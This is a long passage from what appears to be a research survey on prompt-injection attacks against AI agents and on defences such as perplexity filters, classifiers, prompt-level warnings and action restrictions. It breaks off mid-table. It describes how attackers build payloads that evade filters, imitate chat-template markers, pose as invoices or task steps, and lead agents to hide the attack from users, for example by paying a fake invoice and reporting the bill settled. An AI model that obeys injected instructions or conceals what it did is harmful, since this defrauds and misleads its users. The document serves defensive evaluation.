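A perplexity filter uses a language model to score incoming text and flags anything above a threshold. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

where each P is the probability that the model gives a token after seeing the tokens before it. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms average −1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

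GCG's gradient-based search does not optimize for natural wording, so its payloads are garbled. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed perplexity filters for detecting jailbreaks, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. An attacker model generates text from tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other language models usually assign them high probability too. Fluent payloads therefore tend to have low perplexity even when the attack isn't designed to evade the filter.

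Even garbled text can get past a perplexity filter that averages over a whole document. Suppose a tool result contains 30 garbled tokens with a probability of 0.001 each and 70 ordinary ones with a probability of 0.2 each. The whole result has a perplexity of only about 25, compared with 1,000 for the garbled part alone. A filter can avoid this problem by scoring short stretches of text separately.

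### An audit with no detections

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter with a sliding window of 10 tokens. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. With five threshold settings, this gave 3,000 records.

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. A separate rule based on token ratios did filter 803 records.

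The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, and a prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, so there is less evidence than the total suggests. The result mainly confirms that Alon and Kamfonas's method fails on prompts written by people, a limit they had already acknowledged.

The audit also tested jailbreaks rather than attacks on agents. The prompts were user messages, and nobody revised them to evade the filter. The main finding probably applies to agents too, because a perplexity score depends on the text, not the attacker's purpose. Tool results may be even harder to screen, since they often contain reference numbers, prices and field names that raise the perplexity of harmless content.

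Pratap and colleagues also tested a defence that makes seven reworded copies of each prompt, for example by paraphrasing or summarising it, and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Jailbreaks succeeded in 16.0% of conversations with this defence and 13.3% without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that rewording helped, perhaps because a faithful paraphrase preserves the harmful request.

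Rewording might work better against injection than against jailbreaks, because a payload is added to legitimate content, while a jailbreak prompt is largely the request itself. For example, a summariser that keeps only the date, time and tutor from a booking confirmation would remove an injected instruction to log a heart rate. The audit did not test this kind of selective summary.

### TIP under four defences

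Shen and colleagues tested their tree search, TIP, against two prompt-level defences and two filters. The tool columns below appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the range over the same four tools on Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Product | Weather | Booking | Shipping | Range on three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 96% to 100% |
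| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 94% | 93% | 86% to 100% |
| Fine-tuned detector | 90% | 97% | 98% | 68% | 60% to 100% |
| Instruction prevention | 100% | 92% | 61% | 96% | 16% to 95% |
| Sandwich prevention | 100% | 93% | 36% | 49% | 23% to 98% |

The perplexity filter made little difference, as expected from its design. It didn't stop the handwritten payloads either. Their ASR was higher with the filter than without it on the product tool (28% against 16%) and the weather tool (65% against 45%). A filter cannot make a payload more persuasive, so chance or some difference in the set-up must have moved these figures by up to 20 percentage points. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

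TIP mostly got past the fine-tuned detector, a trained classifier, but its search on the shipping tool needed 2,560 queries, compared to 60 without a defence. The detector was more effective against TAP, the older tree search, whose ASR fell from 91% to 47% on the product tool and from 90% to 68% on the weather tool. TAP's attacker model also writes readable sentences, so readable wording alone was not enough to get past this detector reliably.

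Instruction prevention warns the model about instructions in the data, and sandwich prevention repeats the user's request after the data. Neither measures naturalness, yet they produced the lowest ASRs in the table. On the shipping tool, instruction prevention reduced TIP's ASR to 16% on Llama 3.1 8B, and sandwich prevention reduced it to 23% on Llama 3.3 70B. According to the paper's abstract, TIP keeps more than 50% of its effectiveness under the four defences. This is true of the average for each defence, but several individual results are lower.

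Shen and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so readers cannot tell whether TIP got past strict filters or filters that let nearly everything through. They also mention summarisation in their introduction as a defence that TIP withstands, but none of the four defences in their results rewrites the text.

### Whether natural wording causes the success

With a filter in place, an attack has to clear two hurdles:

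ASR = (share of payloads that pass the filter) × (share of those that the agent obeys)

Natural wording may help a payload get past the detector without making the agent more likely to obey it, and may even make the payload less forceful. Suppose a natural-sounding payload passes 90% of the time and the agent obeys it in 20% of those cases, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 18%. A blunt payload that passes only 30% of the time but is obeyed in 80% of those cases has a higher ASR, 24%.

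Comparisons between TAP and GCG can't separate the effect of natural wording from the effect of search quality, because TAP's attacker models write fluently by default. In the earlier results on Qwen3-4B, universal TAP did better than GCG with GPT-5 as its attacker model and worse with GPT-5-mini, although both models write fluent English. This suggests that search quality matters a great deal.

Shen and colleagues credit TIP's success against the trained detector to the step in which the attacker model predicts a normal tool response and builds on it. Their experiments do not test this explanation, since they removed three other parts of the method one at a time but never removed this step.

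One of those parts adapts the search to the defence, for example by asking the attacker model for a different kind of payload after a filter blocks an attempt. According to the paper, removing this part cut TIP's ASR against the trained detector to zero on all four models. The attacker model was still imitating normal tool responses, so imitation alone would not have produced any successful attacks. However, the complete method's figures in this test are identical to those for the shipping tool with no defence, so it is unclear which conditions the researchers compared.

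### ChatInject: a conspicuous payload that works

A payload can also succeed with text that looks out of place. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) uses payloads that imitate a chat template's special markers, which no normal booking confirmation would contain. The attack tries to make the model treat part of a tool result as a message from its user or developer.

Chang and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment. They tested a direct instruction and an invented seven-turn conversation in which the attacker's request seems reasonable, each as plain text and with imitation markers. The table gives the average ASR on six open models from 2024 and 2025.

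| Payload | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction, imitation markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Conversation, plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Conversation, imitation markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The markers raised the average ASR in all four comparisons, so less natural payloads worked better on these models. On InjecAgent, they raised the plain instruction's ASR from 0% to 57% on GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% on Grok-2, whose own format has weaker markers.

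The effect extended to some closed models. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's format, but markers copied from the company's open gpt-oss models raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most effective of seven borrowed formats raised the rate only from 8% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues found that markers have little effect on how a model registers text internally, which seems to conflict with these results. But they recorded internal activity on harmless text, while Chang and colleagues recorded whether agents carried out an attacker's instruction.

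Chang and colleagues tested ProtectAI's classifier and a commercial product, Lakera Guard, on agents running Qwen3-235B and Grok-3. Both detectors reduced ASR for every type of payload and changed which type did best. Although the markers made the conversation more effective when there was no detector, it succeeded more often as plain text when there was one. Since the two versions differed only in the markers, the detectors were probably reacting to them.

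Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in the imitation markers and found that the payloads still did better than plain text on three models. The obvious countermeasure of deleting exact matches to known markers would miss these altered versions, even though the models still responded to them.

### Readable and encoded payloads

*PAIR transfers, CipherChat does not*, a workshop paper by Corrêa, Bunn and colleagues, compared readable payloads with encoded ones. An agent running on Qwen2.5-3B received a request to summarise a file through MCP, and the file contained an instruction to do something else, such as delete a file or send a message. In one condition, an attacker model used a method called PAIR to revise a readable instruction for up to 20 rounds. In the other, the researchers encoded the instruction in Base64, ASCII number codes or Morse code, following a jailbreaking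 method called CipherChat.

The readable payloads succeeded in 19 of 75 searches (25%), while the encoded ones failed in all 150 trials. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the readable payloads succeeded in about 19% of searches, and the encoded ones again never worked.

These figures don't isolate the effect of wording, because PAIR could learn from up to 20 attempts while the encoded text stayed the same. PAIR did best on file deletion, but its successes there came between rounds 2 and 17, so every readable first draft failed, as did the encoded payloads.

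The small models may also have been unable to decode the text. Corrêa and colleagues reject this explanation because the 7-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one, but both could lack the ability. A simple check would be to ask each model to decode the same text in a user message, but the paper doesn't report one. The paper also didn't test a detector, so it does not show which wording evades one.

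### What a controlled test would vary

A controlled test would keep the attacker's goal and the payload's position fixed and vary the three kinds of naturalness separately: whether the wording is probable, whether the payload fits the surrounding content, and whether it is phrased as a command or a statement. This would give eight versions of each payload, all revised the same number of times or not at all.

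Researchers would first run all eight payloads without a detector to measure how often the agent obeys each one. They would then add each detector in turn, set to the same false-alarm rate on ordinary tool results, and record separately whether the detector flags the payload and whether the agent obeys it.

None of the studies above does all of this. The closest are Chang and colleagues' test of paired plain and marked payloads and Ye and colleagues' experiment in rewording payloads that imitate a model's reasoning. Both held the content roughly constant, and in both the payloads did better when they resembled something the model treats as authoritative, which is different from being fluent or blending in with a tool result.

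### The cost of stricter detection

An operator can lower a filter's threshold to catch more natural-sounding payloads, but the filter will then flag more harmless text. These false alarms matter because injections are probably rare in what an agent reads.

Suppose one item in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter detects 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Among a million items:

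- 100 contain an injection, and the filter flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (about 0.9%) are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The result also depends on how often attacks occur, which nobody knows. If one item in 100 contained an injection, about 49% of the alerts would be correct.

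False alarms also interrupt legitimate work. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless items during a task has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Chang and colleagues found that detectors severely reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed, partly because a single flag removed the whole tool result. For example, if a filter deletes the booking confirmation, the tutoring assistant cannot tell the student when the lesson is.

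### Comparing tasks instead of wording

An attacker can reword a payload without limit, but the unwanted task stays the same. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, built a detector on this idea. It uses a language model as a judge and works in three steps:

1. The judge summarises the permitted task and every task in the incoming text, in two to five words each.
2. It labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the permitted one.
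3. The detector groups the related tasks together and raises an alert if any task is left over.

In the tutoring example, the permitted task might be "book lesson" and the payload's task "record heart rate". The judge should classify the two tasks as unrelated, however politely or indirectly the payload is worded.

Wang, Zhang and Gu compared PromptSleuth with other detectors on AgentDojo, including DataSentinel and PromptArmor. DataSentinel is a model fine-tuned to detect injections, while PromptArmor, like PromptSleuth, uses a general language model to judge the text.

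| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 48.8% | 0.01% |
| PromptArmor | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 3.4% | 2.4% |

DataSentinel made no errors on its developers' own benchmark, but its detection ability did not carry over well to new attacks. PromptSleuth missed far fewer attacks, but it depends on how well its judge model summarises. On a larger benchmark built by Wang, Zhang and Gu, its false-alarm rate was 14.5% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and below 0.1% with GPT-5-mini. The weaker judge sometimes misclassified task-like passages in the data as injected tasks. The better judge was slower, averaging 13.6 seconds per check compared with 1.8 seconds.

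PromptSleuth's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo would still be too high for routine use if attacks are rare. With GPT-5-mini as the judge and one injection per 10,000 items, about 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. That is a smaller share than for the hypothetical filter above, because PromptSleuth raises more than twice as many false alarms and detects only slightly more attacks.

The method also works only if the attacker's task looks different from the user's. Wang, Zhang and Gu acknowledge that the judge may treat "send an email" and "write an email" as the same task, even though only the first lets information leave the system. If a student asks the assistant to pay for a lesson and a payload changes the account number, both tasks could become "pay tutor", and the detector would have no unrelated task to flag.

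## Payloads that fit the user's task

A payload can read like ordinary English and get past every filter, yet still fail because the action it requests has nothing to do with the user's task. In the tutoring example, the student wants a chemistry lesson, and booking one doesn't require heart rate data. A capable model may ignore the request for that reason alone.

Kurakin and colleagues built this mismatch into their test by randomly pairing user tasks with attacker goals from unrelated domains. They put the payload in the last tool result of the user's task. At that point the agent normally only has to report back, so the payload must give it a reason to make another tool call. The attacker can claim the authority to demand the call or make it look like part of the user's task.

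### Authority-claiming and task-fitting payloads

Hofer and colleagues read the payloads produced by TAP, their tree search. Some claimed authority, which they call coercive, and others fit the user's task, which they call exploitative.

Authority-claiming payloads are written to override the user's task. Some imitate an alert from the system or its administrators. Others insert a false boundary so that the tool result seems to have ended, or present the text as machine-readable data that the agent must execute. On Qwen3-4B, the small open model, a generic payload of this type often worked on the first attempt. Such a payload does not depend on the user's task, and Hofer and colleagues think this is why universal TAP still worked against that model on travel tasks, which the search had never used.

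GPT-5 mostly ignored such payloads and carried on with the user's task. The payloads that did work on GPT-5 fitted the task in one of two ways:

- Some imitated the content that the user had sent the agent to read. When the task was to read a bill, the payload supplied payment details in the form of a bill. GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but it still included the attacker's details in its plan.
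- Others presented the attacker's action as a condition for finishing the task. When the user wanted a calendar event, the payload made deleting a file look like a step the agent had to complete first.

Hofer and colleagues identified these patterns by reading payloads and did not count how many were of each type. TAP succeeded on few GPT-5 task pairs, so the task-fitting pattern is based on few cases. The attacker model's instructions listed strategies to try, including manipulating authority and exploiting context, so the search did not discover the two approaches unaided. The results do suggest which approach works on which model.

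Kurakin and colleagues observed something that fits this pattern. Their strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, was better at making the unwanted call look necessary by presenting it as a data dependency, meaning a call whose output a legitimate call needs. In the tutoring case, the booking might appear to depend on a value that only the health tracker could return. The researchers had designed their legitimate tasks as chains in which each call uses data from an earlier result, so a false dependency resembles the steps the agent has just taken. Argon was also better at wording its payloads so that they did not arouse the target's suspicion. Again there are no counts, and the agents running on Argon also coordinated better, so it is unclear how much the false dependencies contributed.

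Ma and colleagues provide some indirect numerical evidence. AgentDojo's standard payload is a blunt request that claims to come from the user, while AutoDojo, their adaptive search, usually produces subtler ones. With no defence, the blunt payload succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash (50.4% against 34.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (22.6% against 16.5%), as it had on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo's payloads did slightly better on the two most resistant models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits the pattern Hofer and colleagues describe, but the advantage amounts to only a few cases per model, and not all of AutoDojo's payloads fit the user's task.

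A filter can look for language that tries to override the user, but a task-fitting payload is harder to filter because it looks like the data the agent needs. For example, a filter that removed everything resembling a bill would also remove the real bills.

### How much the user leaves to the content

A payload fits a task more easily when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues tested this by sorting AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups:

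- In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all its details, for example by giving a new address to save. The group also includes questions that only require the agent to look something up.
- In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but leaves some details to the content. A request to pay a bill is parameter-open if the amount and the payee are in the bill.
- In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

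The table shows the ASR for each group with no defence. The fixed payload is AgentDojo's standard one.

| Type of task | Cases | GPT-4o-mini, fixed | GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 127 | 43.3% | 32.3% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
| Parameter-open | 238 | 63.9% | 60.5% | 54.6% | 36.6% |
| Action-open | 24 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 62.5% |

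AutoDojo's results follow the same order on GPT-5.4-mini (3.9%, 8.8% and 33.3%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (11.0%, 16.8% and 41.7%). On Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks succeeded too rarely to show a pattern.

The action-open figures come from only four user tasks, one of which is just to read a web page. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledge that others might classify some of them differently.

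The groups also have different mixes of AgentDojo settings. Most of the fully specified cases are travel tasks, which are harder to attack on GPT-4o-mini, while the action-open cases include no travel tasks. If AutoDojo's success on GPT-4o-mini depended only on the setting, the three rates would be about 44%, 56% and 60%. The setting therefore explains roughly a third of the measured gap between the top and bottom rows. Banking is the only setting with all three types of task, and there AutoDojo's rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash were 13.9%, 23.2% and 66.7%, but the last figure comes from a single user task paired with nine attacker goals.

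Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, 12 of them action-open. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rates again followed the expected order, at 26.1% for fully specified tasks, 69.4% for parameter-open tasks and 81.6% for action-open tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, parameter-open tasks were the most vulnerable, with rates of 23.6%, 65.5% and 52.6% respectively. One of AgentDyn's three settings, which covers everyday errands, showed no consistent order. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent made similar tool calls there for every type of task, and so encountered payloads about equally often. The evidence that fully specified tasks are safer is stronger than the evidence that action-open tasks are more vulnerable than parameter-open ones.

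The wording of the student's request to the tutoring assistant affects how easily an injected action stands out. A call to the health tracker is clearly outside the request if the student has named the tutor, the subject and the hour. But if the student asks the assistant to make a payment using the details on the tutor's invoice, a payment to the attacker's account is still the type of action the student requested.

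If the student asks the assistant to do everything in the tutor's latest message, an attacker who can edit the message only has to add an item. An assistant that carries out the extra item is following the student's request as well as the attacker's. A rule to ignore all instructions in data would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing the student's task. The tutor's items and the attacker's differ only in who wrote them, and the assistant cannot tell from the text alone who wrote each one.

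This also gives attackers a way to get past filters that detect instructions. When one such filter, PIGuard, protected GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of action-open cases.

The agent could ask the user before acting on an unexpected item. GPT-5's tendency to ask questions stopped some of TAP's attacks. But *ASPI*, a 2026 study cited by Ma and colleagues, found that agents become much more susceptible to injection while seeking clarification.

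Ma and colleagues also describe a parameter-open attack in which the user asked an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to pay a bill. The payload made the bill look like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account as the payee. The payload contained no sentence phrased as a command, and PIGuard let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

### What the user sees

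That user had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. An ASR does not take this into account, since it includes an attack whether or not the agent mentions it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, therefore divide successful attacks into two groups, according to what the agent's final reply reveals:

- The Covert Success Rate (CSR) is the share of all trials in which the attack succeeds and the reply does not reveal it.
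- The Overt Success Rate (OSR) is the share in which the attack succeeds and the reply does reveal it.

Every success belongs to exactly one group, so ASR = CSR + OSR. The researchers assume that the user sees only the final reply, not the tool calls or the reasoning that led to it.

Lee and colleagues examined what the agent did after carrying out the attacker's action in 2,087 successful attacks that used existing payloads. In 67.7% of covert successes, it went back to the user's task before replying. In 70.9% of overt successes, it stopped and replied straight away. They explain this by the final reply's tendency to summarise whatever the agent did last. The tutoring assistant is likely to mention the heart rate if it replies right after logging it, but to talk about the lesson if it books that before replying. The rule has many exceptions, since the agent did not return to the user's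 task in almost a third of covert successes.

Lee and colleagues then designed a payload that is worded as a message from the user and tells the agent to return to the original task after carrying out the attacker's action. They tested it on all 949 AgentDojo cases. The table compares its results with those of AgentDojo's standard payload, both without a defence. The hidden share is CSR divided by ASR.

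| Target model | Standard payload: ASR | CSR | Hidden share | New payload: ASR | CSR | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

The new payload had a higher CSR than the standard one on all four models, but it made successful attacks more likely to stay hidden only on Llama. On the other three, CSR rose because more attacks succeeded. The standard payload already includes a statement that the agent can complete the user's task afterwards, which may be why the new one did little more to keep successful attacks hidden on those three models.

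Adding the return instruction to a payload that lacks one is a better test of the explanation. ChatInject, the attack that imitates chat markers, succeeded in 32.1% of cases on Llama, and only 8% of those successes were hidden. With the return instruction added, the hidden share rose to 70% but the success rate rose only to 37.5%, so measuring success alone would miss most of the change.

Disclosure also depended on the type of action. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new payload had an ASR of 100% and a CSR of 90% in the Slack setting, compared with 58% and 29% in banking. Lee and colleagues suggest that banking actions often produce a confirmation, which the agent passes on to the user.

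One prompt-level defence warns the agent to ignore instructions in tool results. On Qwen3-235B, the new payload's ASR stayed about the same with this warning, at 56.9%, but its CSR fell from 36.0% to 21.0%. The warning seems to have made the agent more likely to mention the attacks. It had no comparable effect on the hidden share for the other three models.

A user may still discover an attack that counted as a covert success. Under the new payload, Qwen3-235B completed 35% of user tasks, down from 90% without an attack, and the other models also completed fewer. A user who receives a wrong or incomplete answer may investigate, and a victim of theft may notice the missing money later. All the tests ended after a single reply, and the four models date from 2024 and 2025.

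The figures also depend on a judge model, GPT-4o, which decided whether each reply revealed the attack. It received the user's request, the attacker's goal and the agent's reply, with instructions to choose "covert" when in doubt. To check its labels, Lee and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two people label 500 successful attacks too. GPT-4o classified 198 as covert, Claude Haiku 214 and the people 201. These totals are close, but the labels could still differ on individual replies, and the researchers do not report how often they matched.

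A more basic limitation is that the judge and the human labellers were looking for an attack, and the judge knew the attacker's goal. An ordinary user might skim past a sentence that the judge or labellers would call overt. The judge's rules also count a reply as overt if it contains a detail from the attack that the user's request did not include, such as an account number. But someone who asks an agent to pay a bill may not know the correct account number, and so might not notice the attacker's. CSR is based on what a reply contains, and Lee and colleagues did not test what ordinary users notice.

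### Injection as social engineering

Hofer and colleagues call TAP's payloads "social engineering", a security term for deceiving people into giving away information or access. The term suggests an argument about what kind of problem prompt injection is.

Many older injection attacks rely on malformed input. For example, when a website asks for a name, the attacker enters characters that the database interprets as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the name can never act as a command. Language models have no such separation, and a task-fitting payload contains nothing malformed to detect. It resembles a fake invoice sent to a company's accounts department, while an authority-claiming payload resembles a phone call from someone pretending to be the boss. Both frauds depend on how plausible the request seems.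 On this view, better training and detection will reduce successful attacks but not eliminate them, just as well-trained staff still pay some fake invoices.

The comparison with fraud does not fit all the evidence. GCG's garbled payloads hijacked Qwen3-4B in almost a quarter of trials, and ChatInject's imitation markers would mean nothing to an accounts clerk. These attacks are more like malformed input. An attacker can also test hundreds of payloads on a copy of the target's model, which a fraudster cannot do with a clerk.

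The main reply to the argument is that an action-level defence can block a tool call however plausible the payload, just as a company can require a second signature for large payments however convincing the invoice. Ma and colleagues favour this approach because an attacker can always rerun the search against an improved text detector. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that defences should perhaps not depend only on making the model more resistant.

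Vague requests make such permissions harder to set. If the student asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the software must decide whether to trust the account number in it. The student might also ask the assistant to do whatever a message says, in which case the limits on its actions have to come from somewhere other than the message.

Three defences that restrict tool calls kept ASR at or below 11% for all three types of task on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of them, Progent, was weaker on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 5 of the 24 action-open attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the defences' protection to strict policies, because Progent and DRIFT, another of the three, allowed only tools that read information on many action-open tasks. Such policies also stop the agent from carrying out the items on the list that the user wanted.

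## Filters, prompts and training retested against adaptive attackers

Developers usually test a defence with payloads written before the defence existed, and many report an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. Two groups of researchers have repeated such tests with attackers that revise their payloads, and the ASR rose against nearly every filter, prompt-level defence and trained defence that had looked strong.

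### What a fixed payload measures

Ma and colleagues tested the filter PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. AgentDojo's standard payload failed in all 389 cases. If the cases are independent, this puts the payload's true success rate below about 0.8% (3/389) with 95% confidence. AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases.

The rule gave the wrong answer because all 389 cases used the same template with different goals filled in. The zero shows that PIGuard recognises that template. A filter that deleted any sentence containing one stock phrase from the template might score just as well, but it would not stop an attacker who changed the phrase.

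A low ASR can also be due to the model rather than the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard payload never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence installed, so a defence that did nothing would have scored a 0% ASR on that model. The paper's adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues date the decline of fixed payloads to mid-2025. The decline was not quite complete, since Nasr and colleagues still measured a 30% success rate for the standard payload on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on many current models, testing with fixed payloads can no longer distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

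Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle. Ma and colleagues recall that many defences were reported to be highly robust to fixed attacks but broke once somebody adapted the attack to them. A later study broke 13 defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests, so an adaptive test is not enough unless the attacker is good at adapting.

### Twelve defences and the attacks that broke them

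Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For each one they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, from four kinds:

- The gradient attack was GCG, which needs the model's weights.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model with no safety training made five attempts per session and saw the target's output and a score after each. It ran 32 sessions for each test case and trained on the results. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The score depended on the probability the target gave to the desired text, so the attacker needed token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.
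- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised payloads from a pool of earlier ones, using the target's output and a critic model's score from 1 to 10. The pool kept the best payload of each length and degree of novelty, so that the search would not settle on one idea. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with prizes.

The table shows which attacks the researchers used on each defence. For the agent tests, the ASR is for the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

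| Defence | How it works | Test | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Agents | Search, people | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Agents | Search, people | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised passage to the prompt | Jailbreaks | Gradients, reinforcement learning | 96%, 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
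| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Text tasks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Agents | Search, people | 96% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | Agents | Search, people | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Agents | Search, people | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Agents | Search, people | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | Agents | Search, people | 90% |
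| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Text tasks | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's tool calls with those of a second run on a different task | Agents | Search, people | 89% |

The attacks had a success rate of 90% or more against nine of the 12 defences. For DataSentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's, which is about what an undefended model achieves. The researchers checked every success by hand because the reinforcement learning attacker sometimes raised its score without succeeding.

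Later papers describe this study differently. Ma and colleagues call its attacker white-box and add that its results relied on feedback from human experts. Kurakin and colleagues say that payloads written by language models broke all 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues report that reinforcement learning broke four defences, including RPO, and the search broke the other eight. They say the search ran without human guidance and the contest was a separate exercise. By their account, only the attack on RPO, a jailbreak defence, used gradients, so all the study's evidence about agents comes from black-box attacks. The attackers still had much more information than most outsiders would. Against the classifiers, for instance, the search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt.

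Telling the attacker model how the defence worked made the attack more successful in the one case where the researchers tested this, which was MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. The search broke 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker model was not told this. When it was told, it learned to write payloads that took effect only in the first run, and the ASR rose to 95%.

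The defences modestly increased the number of queries a successful search needed. The median was 13 queries on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with either prompt-level defence, between 20 and 22 with PromptGuard, Model Armor or MELON, 30 with ProtectAI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate how many queries an attacker needs, especially against PIGuard.

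The result also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with ProtectAI, and it did not reach 90% with any defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these figures. They also report that most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries and that results varied a lot between runs, so several fresh starts might help more than one long search. Nobody had tried this when they wrote. The variation also makes it hard to tell whether Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini.

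### AutoDojo's method

Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker can break a defence at all. Ma and colleagues asked how much an ordinary outsider could achieve with a few attempts. AutoDojo's attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, works on one attacker goal at a time:

1. The software takes payloads from existing attacks, including AgentDojo's own, and tests each on every user task that reads the same content. It ranks them by the number of tasks on which they work.
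2. The attacker model receives the five best payloads with their success counts, and the document that will contain the new payload. It tries to work out why some did better than others and whether the agent probably has a filter, a prompt-level defence or limits on its actions. It then recommends a change.
3. The attacker model writes one new payload. It may change one element of the leading payload, combine two that partly work, or reshape one to match the document. If nothing has worked so far, it tries a strategy that the ranking does not yet contain.
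4. The software tests the new payload on the same user tasks and adds it to the ranking.

After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new payload. If the search keeps revising the same payload without improving it, the software makes the search change strategy.

Suppose five student requests each lead the tutoring assistant to read the same tutor profile. Three starting payloads succeed on zero, one and two of the five requests. The most successful payload reads like part of the profile, while the other two are blunt orders. From this difference, the attacker model might generate the hypothesis that a filter is removing orders. Its next payload would then match the style of the profile more closely.

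The attacker model's instructions include the exact tool calls that would fulfil the attacker's goal, which contain the names of some of the agent's tools. An outsider might not have this information.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the workplace setting because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. They also tested two of the models in AgentDyn's three settings, which cover coding, shopping and everyday errands. They did not test CaMeL, an action-level defence, on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs separate policies for each setting.

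The table gives AgentDojo results for two of the models. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's standard payload, and the utility figures come from runs without an attack. The last row gives the range for four action-level defences, which held up best. One of them, Progent, allowed 7.7% of AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: fixed | AutoDojo | Utility | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: fixed | AutoDojo | Utility |
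|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| Reminder (prompt-level) | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
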